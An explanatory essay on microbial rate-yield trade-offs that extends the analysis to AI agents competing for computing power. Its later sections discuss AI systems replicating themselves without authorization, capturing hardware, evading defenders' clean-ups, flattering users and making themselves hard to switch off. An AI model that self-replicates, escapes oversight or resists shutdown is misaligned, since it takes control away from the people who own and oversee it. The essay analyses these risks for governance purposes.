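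Yield includes secreted carbon in the total consumed, but bacterial growth efficiency leaves it out. Suppose a bacterium takes up 100 units of carbon, turns 40 into biomass, respires 40 and secretes 20 as enzymes and slime. Its yield is 40/100, or 0.40, and its bacterial growth efficiency is 40/80, or 0.50. In a community, other species may eat what the bacterium secretes, so overflow metabolism could reduce one strain's yield considerably but have much less effect on the efficiency of the whole soil.

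Carbon use efficiency can also be misleading when carbon isn't the limiting resource. Cells that use surplus carbon to obtain scarce phosphorus have a low carbon use efficiency, but they may produce as much biomass from each unit of phosphorus as cells with a higher one.

Measurement error can create a relation between growth and efficiency. Suppose bacteria in a water sample produce 10 units of biomass and respire 40, giving an efficiency of 0.20. A researcher who overestimates production at 15 units will calculate an efficiency of 0.27, and one who underestimates it at 5 will calculate 0.11. If this error varies between samples, those with higher apparent growth will also have higher apparent efficiency, even if true growth and efficiency are the same in every sample.

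Growth and respiration are usually measured separately, which adds to the uncertainty. *A novel method to simultaneously estimate bacterial respiration and growth* (Cakin, Millington and colleagues, February 2026) describes a way to estimate both from changes in oxygen, so that both estimates apply to the same culture over the same period. An error in the oxygen readings could still affect both, so a comparison with direct measurements of biomass would remain useful.

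### Can one curve describe both patterns?

In nutrient-poor lakes and seas, growth rate and efficiency tend to rise together. Lipson proposed in 2015 that this positive relation and the negative one in richer conditions are parts of a single curve, in which efficiency rises with growth rate while upkeep is the main drain on food and falls once faster growth becomes wasteful.

An invented example can illustrate the shape. Take Pirt's upkeep equation and add a cost that rises in proportion to growth rate:

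1/Y = 1/Y_G + m/μ + aμ.

The new term, aμ, is a simple way to represent the food wasted in fast growth. With Y_G = 0.5 and m = 0.05 as before, and a = 0.8, yield changes as follows.

| Growth rate (per hour) | Yield |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.35 |

A researcher who compared the first and third rows would find that faster growth is more efficient. Comparing the third and last rows would give the opposite result, and comparing the first and last would show almost no difference. Yield peaks at a growth rate of √(m/a), so a microbe with higher upkeep needs reaches its best yield at a faster growth rate. Almost any result would fit the curve unless a researcher can estimate the position of the peak in advance.

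Lipson's curve also combines different kinds of growth rate. Chemostat experiments use a microbe's actual growth rate, which changes with its food supply, while comparisons between species, such as those based on ribosomal genes, use each species' maximum rate. A bacterium with a high maximum rate may spend most of its life nearly starving, so it would be on the right of the curve by its maximum rate but on the left by its actual rate.

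Roller and colleagues' later results fit the falling part of the curve, if maximum growth rate is the right measure. Cheng and colleagues' eight evolved *E. coli* strains do not clearly follow the curve, because their yields varied widely but did not fall as growth rate rose. The 2009 yeast results are harder to reconcile with a single curve for all strains, since the fastest-growing yeasts had some of the highest yields even though sugar was plentiful. The curve more plausibly describes how one microbe responds to changes in its food supply than how microbes differ from each other. Researchers could test it by growing many species at several rates each, with the same limiting nutrient, and checking whether each species' yield rises and then falls.

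Low efficiency in nutrient-poor water may also have little to do with upkeep. Lipson notes that a shortage of phosphorus can limit both growth and efficiency, so the two may rise together without either causing the other. Plankton may also keep resource-intensive transporters and swimming equipment ready for scarce nutrients. Selection may favour this readiness over using food efficiently in open water, where other cells can easily take whatever food one cell saves.

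Temperature also complicates these comparisons, because warming often makes a microbe grow faster and less efficiently, which can produce a plastic trade-off across seasons or sites. In aquatic studies, efficiency tends to fall as temperature rises, though some researchers attribute this to nutrient supply. Short-term warming can also reduce carbon use efficiency in soil, but microbial communities may adapt over time. In the Colorado forest, cold alone should have slowed growth and perhaps raised yield, so it does not explain why the winter community was fast and inefficient.

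### Three strategies instead of two

Some microbes grow slowly because they use food for something other than growth, so they don't fit on a scale from fast and wasteful to slow and efficient. The soil bacterium *Sorangium cellulosum* grows slowly and has a very low apparent yield, partly because it uses a lot of its food to make fats and signalling compounds.

Malik, Martiny and colleagues (2019), in *Defining trait-based microbial strategies with consequences for soil carbon cycling*, therefore propose three strategies for soil microbes:

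- **High yield:** the microbe puts most of its food into building new cells.
- **Resource acquisition:** it invests in obtaining food, for example by secreting enzymes that break down plant remains or by making more transporters.
- **Stress tolerance:** it invests in survival, for example by making substances that protect it from drought.

Malik and colleagues argue that growth rate in soil results from both yield and the rate at which a microbe acquires food, so similar growth rates can come from different combinations of the two. They do not count fast growth as one of the strategies. Some microbes in dry soil may grow slowly and inefficiently because they use resources to stay alive.

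Malik and colleagues' scheme predicts high yield where food is plentiful and stress is low, because scarcity forces microbes to devote more of their resources to getting food. This differs from the usual association between scarcity and efficiency. Roller and Schmidt (2015), in *The physiology and ecological implications of efficient growth*, propose instead that limited resources in spatially structured habitats favour microbes that produce the most offspring from each unit of food.

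These predictions may apply to different kinds of scarcity. If a small supply of sugar reaches separate clusters of cells, an efficient cluster can turn the sugar it saves into more cells. If the food is tough plant material, a cell that makes no enzymes to break it down may have nothing to eat. Suppose one microbe can turn 60 percent of its carbon into biomass but reaches only 10 units of carbon. Another makes large amounts of these enzymes and turns only 30 percent into biomass, but reaches 50 units. The first makes 6 units of biomass and the second makes 15, provided it keeps most of the food its enzymes release.

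A third trait can also hide a trade-off between two others. Litchman, Edwards and Klausmeier (2015), in *Microbial resource utilization traits and trade-offs*, describe a three-way trade-off in phytoplankton, the microscopic algae and bacteria that drift in water and live by photosynthesis. Species that are better at one of three things tend to be worse at the other two: competing when phosphorus is always scarce, growing fast when it is plentiful, and storing it. This pattern appears only when researchers analyse all three traits together. A comparison of growth rate and yield alone could likewise miss a trade-off if some species also use food for enzymes, storage or protection from drought.

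## Whether the flask results carry over to competing AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks with little supervision. If agents can copy themselves and compete for computing power, the fastest copiers seem likely to outnumber the rest, as the fastest growers do in a shared flask. No published work seems to apply the rate-yield trade-off to AI agents, so any comparison is an inference from microbiology. How well it holds depends on whether agents give up efficiency for speed, who pays for the computing, and who decides how many copies to run.

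### The selection argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection will act on AI agents because it needs only variation, inheritance and differences in how well variants spread, none of which requires genes or cells. He expects agents to differ in their goals and abilities, new agents to resemble older ones because developers adapt, copy or imitate what already works, and some variants to spread more than others. He gives the example of web browsers, where Chrome displaced Internet Explorer because users preferred it, and Microsoft then built its next browser on the same underlying technology.

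Hendrycks mentions speed mainly as a reason why AI evolution could be quick. An AI could copy itself perfectly and without limit, and many generations could pass in minutes. That affects how fast selection works but doesn't determine which traits it favours. Hendrycks expects it to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps an agent spread at the expense of others, with or without selfish intent. The traits that could help include the ability to copy itself onto other computers, but also efficiency, accuracy, usefulness, merely appearing useful, and being hard to switch off.

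More recent work distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. People choose which systems to copy under "breeder" conditions, while the systems spread by themselves under "ecosystem" conditions. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their view that uncontrolled evolution of AI is a grave threat and that even breeding can go wrong. They point out that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a tester who tries 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure.

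This worry about breeding is serious but has little to do with copying speed. The authors' institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says evolvable AI is likely to be selected for increasing cognitive capacity. TechRadar reports a concern closer to the flask results, which is that AI systems already share energy and computing power with people, and an AI that replicated itself efficiently would eventually divert resources people need to survive. "Efficiently" here seems to mean that the AI is good at replicating, not that it uses little computing power per copy.

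The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks current AI is closer to a domesticated animal than a wild one. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that with current methods, people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. But in *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed with one another.

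The claim that raw copying speed will decide the competition is narrower than what most of these writers defend. It is still worth testing, because it could be true in some settings even if it is false in general.

### Why faster answers cost more

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To make each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) from memory and do arithmetic with them. Reading the parameters takes the same time whether the chip is answering one request or many. Companies therefore process requests in batches, so that many users share each reading.

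Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, begins with a model that fits on one chip. Let N be the number of parameters, p the bytes that each one takes up, B the chip's memory speed in bytes per second, C its arithmetic speed in operations per second, and b the number of requests in the batch. The time per token is then

t = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C),

because the chip can read and calculate at the same time and has to wait for whichever takes longer. The chip time used per token is t/b.

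A model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each can run on an H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip. At the chip's rated speeds, reading the parameters takes about 4.8 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one request takes 0.016 milliseconds. A lone user gets about 206 tokens per second. With 300 requests in the batch, each user still gets 206 tokens per second, and the chip produces 300 times as many tokens in total. With 600, each user gets half the speed and the total hardly changes.

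In this simplest case there is almost no trade-off, because a batch of about 300 gives both the greatest speed and the lowest cost. Smaller batches waste chip capacity without speeding up answers, and larger ones slow every answer without saving money.

The trade-off appears when a provider splits a model across several chips to speed it up. Each chip then has fewer parameters to read, but the chips must exchange results many times for each token, and every exchange takes time. Past some number of chips, adding more makes the model slower. Erdil calculates that if the connections between chips could carry unlimited data, running a large model at its top speed would cost only about three times as much per token as the arithmetic alone. Real connections can carry only so much data, and larger batches produce more data to exchange. Fast service therefore needs small batches, so the chips read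 the parameters for only a few users at a time.

Measurements show that the trade-off can be steep. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes one configuration in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the output of each graphics processing unit (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models) from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. A roughly tenfold increase in speed therefore reduced output by a factor of about thirty. Each GPU serves about 236 users at once at the slower speed, but each user needs more than one GPU at the faster speed.

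Customers can already buy the faster end of this trade-off. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) reports that Anthropic charged roughly 6 to 12 times as much for a mode of its Claude models that ran 2.5 times as fast, and attributes the speed to smaller batches rather than special hardware. The price is only a rough guide to the extra computing, because such modes may also earn higher profit margins, as SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) suggest.

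AI systems face something like a rate-yield trade-off, in which faster work gives less output per unit of computing. The microbial terms need some care, though, because an agent's rate of work is different from its rate of copying. Tokens are also a poor measure of yield, since an agent can produce many useless ones.

A better measure is the expected cost of getting a correct solution from a model, as defined in *Cost-of-Pass* (2025). If each attempt costs $1 and half succeed, a correct solution costs $2 on average. A model that costs 60 cents per attempt but succeeds a quarter of the time would cost $2.40 per correct solution. In the paper's comparisons, small models were cheapest for basic quantitative tasks, but models that write out long chains of reasoning were cheapest for complex ones, even though their tokens cost more.

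### Ways to gain both speed and economy

A badly arranged system can become both faster and more efficient, as with the *E. coli* strains with too many ribosomal genes. One way to do this in an AI model is to store each parameter in fewer bits, so that the chips have less to read. The table shows Erdil's results for Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, at the setting that best suits a customer who values speed highly.

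| Bits per parameter | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83 | $0.70 |
| 8 | 99 | $0.37 |
| 4 | 122 | $0.23 |

The 4-bit version is almost 50 percent faster than the 16-bit one and costs a third as much. These figures don't account for any loss of accuracy from storing the parameters less precisely, which would reduce the benefit.

Speculative decoding speeds up a model without changing the text it would be likely to produce. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them all in a single pass. The system keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one that the large model rejects, and replaces that one. If the large model accepts each token with probability a, and the small one drafts g at a time, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per pass as

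(1 − a^g)/(1 − a).

With an acceptance rate of 80 percent and five drafted tokens, the large model produces an average of about 3.4 tokens per pass. If each pass of the small model takes a tenth as long as a pass of the large one, the system generates text about 2.2 times as fast. In Erdil's fuller model, speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a fixed cost per token. NVIDIA reports that it triples another model's output per GPU at 100 tokens per second for each user, but the company has an interest in making its hardware look good.

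Erdil estimates that each new generation of NVIDIA chips has also raised speed by about 25 percent at a fixed cost per token. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) says that new hardware brings a jump in performance every year, while software improves continuously. An agent that is both faster and cheaper than its rivals may therefore just be using newer hardware. Once its rivals have the same hardware, the trade-off between them returns.

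An agent can also gain speed by using a smaller model. Erdil's rule of thumb is that speed falls with the square root of a model's size, so a model with a hundredth of the parameters runs about ten times as fast. It is also cheaper per token, but less capable. The smaller model resembles the shortened RNA in Spiegelman's test tube, which copied itself faster because it no longer had to carry genes for what the experimenters supplied. A small model may copy itself faster than larger ones but then be unable to do the work that pays for the copies.

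Slowing an agent down saves less when it has a long history to keep track of, as many agents do. A model keeps a record of the text it has already processed and reads this record again for every new token. Each request has its own record, so larger batches don't spread the cost of reading it, as they do for the parameters. For the model Mistral Large 2, with 100,000 tokens of earlier text, reading the record alone would cost about $6 per million new tokens at Erdil's prices. In batches of more than seven requests, reading the records takes longer than reading the parameters.

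### Two agents, one pool or two budgets

To see how much the allocation of computing matters, suppose a fast agent and an efficient agent run the same kind of model. The fast agent works twice as quickly but needs three GPUs per copy instead of one. Making a copy takes work, such as finding a machine and setting it up, so the fast agent doubles in number every day and the efficient agent every two days. This trade-off is much gentler than the one SemiAnalysis measured.

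Both agents start with ten copies. In the first case, they share 3,000 idle GPUs, and either can take any that are still free. In the second, each has an owner who can pay for at most 1,500 GPUs.

| | Fast agent | Efficient agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per copy | 3 | 1 |
| Jobs per copy per day | 2 | 1 |
| Jobs per GPU per day | 0.67 | 1 |
| Copies when the open pool is full | 967 | 98 |
| Jobs per day from the open pool | 1,934 | 98 |
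| Copies when each budget is fully used | 500 | 1,500 |
| Jobs per day from each budget | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The open pool fills after 6.6 days, with the fast agent holding 97 percent of the GPUs. Together, the agents then do about 2,030 jobs a day, although the same hardware could do 3,000 if every copy were efficient. As in the shared flask, the fast agent takes the GPUs that the efficient one leaves free.

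With separate budgets, the fast agent reaches its limit after 5.6 days, when the efficient agent has only about 70 copies, but it can't take the efficient agent's GPUs. The efficient agent has more copies from the twelfth day onwards and uses its whole budget after about two weeks. As in the droplets, it needs enough time to finish growing. Its advantage is smaller in work done than in copies, because each fast copy does twice as much work, so counting copies can mislead just as counting cells of different sizes can.

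*Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) describes such contests with two ratios. An efficient type takes τ times as long as a fast one to use a given amount of resource, and makes ν times as many offspring from it. A rate-yield trade-off requires τ > ν > 1. The agents in the example meet this condition with τ = 3 and ν = 1.5, because the efficient one takes three times as long to use a given number of GPU-hours and completes 1.5 times as many jobs with them. If τ were smaller than ν, the efficient agent would also produce faster, so there would be no trade-off.

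Computing also differs from sugar in that running an agent on a GPU doesn't use the GPU up. But an hour in which a GPU stands idle is lost, so an efficient agent in an open pool can't save computing for later, even if its rivals don't take it. An owner who pays by the hour can save the money instead. A budget therefore protects savings from rivals, as the wall of a droplet does, and also lets the agent's owner spend them later.

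### Where computing is open and where it is metered

Most paid services resemble the second case, because the customer who runs an agent pays for any tokens or GPU time it wastes. But agents can also share a budget. If a company pays for a cluster and lets all its teams' agents use it without charging them, the cluster becomes a commons, where each team gains by running more copies and the slowdown affects everyone.

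Whether scarcity favours efficiency depends on this distinction. NVIDIA describes some data centres as limited by their power supply, and reports that its newer Blackwell chips produce ten times as much output per megawatt as the previous generation. A shortage of electricity or chips makes such gains more valuable to whoever pays the bill. In an open pool, a shortage only makes the pool smaller. If the example had 300 GPUs instead of 3,000, the fast agent would still take most of them, though its share would fall from 97 to about 90 percent because all the GPUs would be in use sooner. A chip shortage alone therefore doesn't imply that AI agents will become more economical, just as scarce food alone doesn't imply it for microbes.

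Scarcity matters more when agents have to cover their own costs, because it raises the price of compute. At Erdil's price of $2 per GPU-hour, a job costs the fast agent $72 and the efficient one $48. If customers pay $80 per job, both make a profit. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the costs rise to $90 and $60, so the fast agent loses $10 on every job while the efficient one still makes $20.

*What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* imagines a market of this kind, in which agents pay for their own tokens and spend their surplus on descendants. One agent learns to use fewer tokens, so it can bid less than its rivals and win more work. Another takes on jobs that are too hard for it, uses up its tokens and goes broke. The story is fiction and isn't evidence of how real agents would behave, but it does show how copying can favor efficient agents when copies cost money.

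### Copies that customers ask for

In the two-agent example, both agents decide when to copy themselves. With a commercial AI system, the company running it decides, and runs more copies when it has more customers. Few customers would notice if each copy took ten minutes to make instead of one. The company is limited by how much hardware it can get and how much demand it can find.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) describes AI systems that design their successors, while people decide, at least at first, which systems receive computing power and therefore which lineages grow. A lineage that produced designs twice as fast would gain nothing under this arrangement unless people liked the results.

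Selection by buyers can still have bad effects. Hendrycks argues that an agent may spread by seeming useful when it isn't, for example by telling users what they want to hear. It may also make itself so essential to a business that nobody wants to switch it off. Neither strategy requires rapid copying, and the second could work well for an agent that spreads slowly. An account of AI evolution that focused on copying speed might miss both.

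Buyers may also favour AI that does the work itself faster. Erdil models a customer who values a token in proportion to its speed raised to some power, and finds that a power of about three fits the market data for open models from 2024. This customer would pay eight times as much per token for twice the speed. To them, the fast version of Claude would be worth up to about 16 times the ordinary price, which is more than the reported premium.

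Paid computing doesn't always favour efficiency, because customers may pay more for faster work. In the example, the fast agent's cost per job is 1.5 times its rival's. If customers will pay more than 1.5 times as much for a job done in half the time, the fast agent earns a better return on its spending. This advantage doesn't depend on an open pool, but it does depend on having customers who reward speed, which a microbe in a droplet doesn't have.

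### One agent, two modes

A company can serve the same model in small batches to one customer and in large batches to another. In microbiological terms, this is a plastic trade-off, like the one in an *E. coli* cell that changes its metabolism as its sugar supply changes.

If an agent can switch between a fast mode and a cheap one, selection may not favour either a purely fast type or a purely efficient type. Suppose that ordinary jobs pay $80 and urgent ones $150, with GPUs at $2 an hour. An agent that can switch makes $32 on each ordinary job in its cheap mode and $78 on each urgent job in its fast mode. An agent with only the fast mode makes $8 on each ordinary job, and one with only the cheap mode can't take urgent jobs. Success then depends mostly on whether the agent, or the company that runs it, recognises which jobs are worth hurrying.

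The slow mode is efficient only when there are many requests, because it saves resources by processing them in a batch that shares each reading of the parameters. A single agent on its own GPU loses that benefit, so it can't save much by working slowly, and the analogy with droplets partly fails.

Copies of the same agent can share a batch because they use the same parameters. A lineage in one data centre could therefore cost less to run than one scattered across separate machines. This is a little like how efficient microbes do well in clusters, although the microbes benefit from food their relatives save rather than from shared work.

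Some differences between agents are harder to remove. If one agent needs twice as many tokens as another to finish the same job, changing the batch size won't close the gap. Selection could act on that difference much as it acts on inherited yield, but only if someone measures the cost of finished jobs and chooses agents accordingly.

### When the first to arrive keeps the hardware

The strongest reason to worry about speed is that agents might compete for computing power only once. Serial transfer gives both strains fresh food every cycle, but the first agents to spread could occupy hardware and then defend it. The competition would then be one long expansion, with no later cycle in which a slow agent could recover.

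Flask experiments could understate the advantage of speed among AI agents, because each cycle allows only a few doublings. Microbes diluted a hundredfold double fewer than seven times before the next dilution, whereas an agent growing from one copy to a million doubles about 20 times. A rival that doubled half as often would have about a thousand copies by then.

An early start can make up for slow copying. In the two-agent example, if the efficient agent had started about nine days before the fast one, it would hold half of the open pool when the pool filled. The winner could therefore be whichever agent was released first, though this doesn't make permanent capture less dangerous.

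An agent may have difficulty keeping captured hardware, since most of it belongs to someone who can cut its power or take it back. Captured chips also lose value as better ones arrive. Suppose one agent holds 90 percent of all computing capacity and gains none of what people add later. If total capacity doubles every year, its share falls to 45 percent after one year and 22.5 percent after two. To stay ahead, the agent would need to keep buying or seizing new hardware.

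An efficient agent might pay for more GPUs with its profits. Efficiency would then become a source of growth, because the agent's advantage would compound instead of counting only once for each budget. With GPUs at $2 an hour and jobs at $80, the efficient agent makes a 67 percent profit on what it spends, and the fast agent makes 11 percent. If each could reinvest everything once a day and still find customers, the efficient agent's budget would grow about 36-fold in a week, while the fast agent's would roughly double.

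The same calculation can favour the fast agent. If customers pay $150 for its quicker work while the efficient agent's jobs still sell for $80, the fast agent's profit rises to 108 percent and it grows faster than its rival. Reinvestment therefore strengthens whichever agent earns more per dollar, whether or not it works faster, and early success can lead to lasting control of hardware. The time it takes to copy a program has little effect on which agent grows faster.

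### Stolen computing

An agent that runs on machines without their owners' permission doesn't pay for the resources it wastes. All the poorly protected machines on the internet are a shared pool open to such agents, so the comparison with a shared flask fits them best.

Müller and colleagues cite recent work in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instruction and made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say this ability did not evolve but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. These results make it harder to dismiss the open pool as imaginary, but they do not show whether the copies could last for months while people try to remove them.

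Boudry compares self-copying AI to computer viruses and worms, which have been spreading, and sometimes changing, since the 1980s without taking over the internet. An industry has grown up to defend against them. This history is good evidence that copying quickly isn't enough to take over, but weaker evidence about agents that, unlike ordinary worms, could study a defence and invent a way around it.

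Defenders change what selection favours, as outflow does in a chemostat. If they remove half of all copies every 36 hours, the fast agent, which doubles every day, keeps spreading, while the efficient one, which doubles every two days, dies out. If they remove half every 20 hours, both die out. Periodic clean-ups resemble serial transfer. If defenders delete 99 percent of the copies at random and then stop deleting until the fast agent has recovered, the ratio of efficient to fast copies falls tenfold each round.

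But an agent that takes more hardware may be easier to notice. If defenders remove half of the fast copies every 20 hours but take 60 hours to remove half of the efficient ones, the efficient agent spreads while the fast one disappears. The efficient agent survives because it is harder to find, not because it saves computing for its descendants. Similarly, some slow-growing microbes win because they die more slowly when food runs out.

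Stolen machines could also remove the trade-off. If each machine can run only a single copy, the agent can't join a large batch, so it saves little by working slowly. Selection can then favour speed up to the point where more speed would get the agent detected or sacrifice abilities it needs to break into the next machine.

People can reduce this risk by making the open pool smaller. The original paper on evolvable AI, as summarized by The Living Library, proposes controlling replication and changing selection pressures so that deception and loss of control bring no advantage. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that the difference between breeder and ecosystem conditions will be hard to govern until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. For copying speed, two useful measurements would be the share of an agent's computing that someone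 has knowingly paid for, and the share of its copies that a person or company decided to start.
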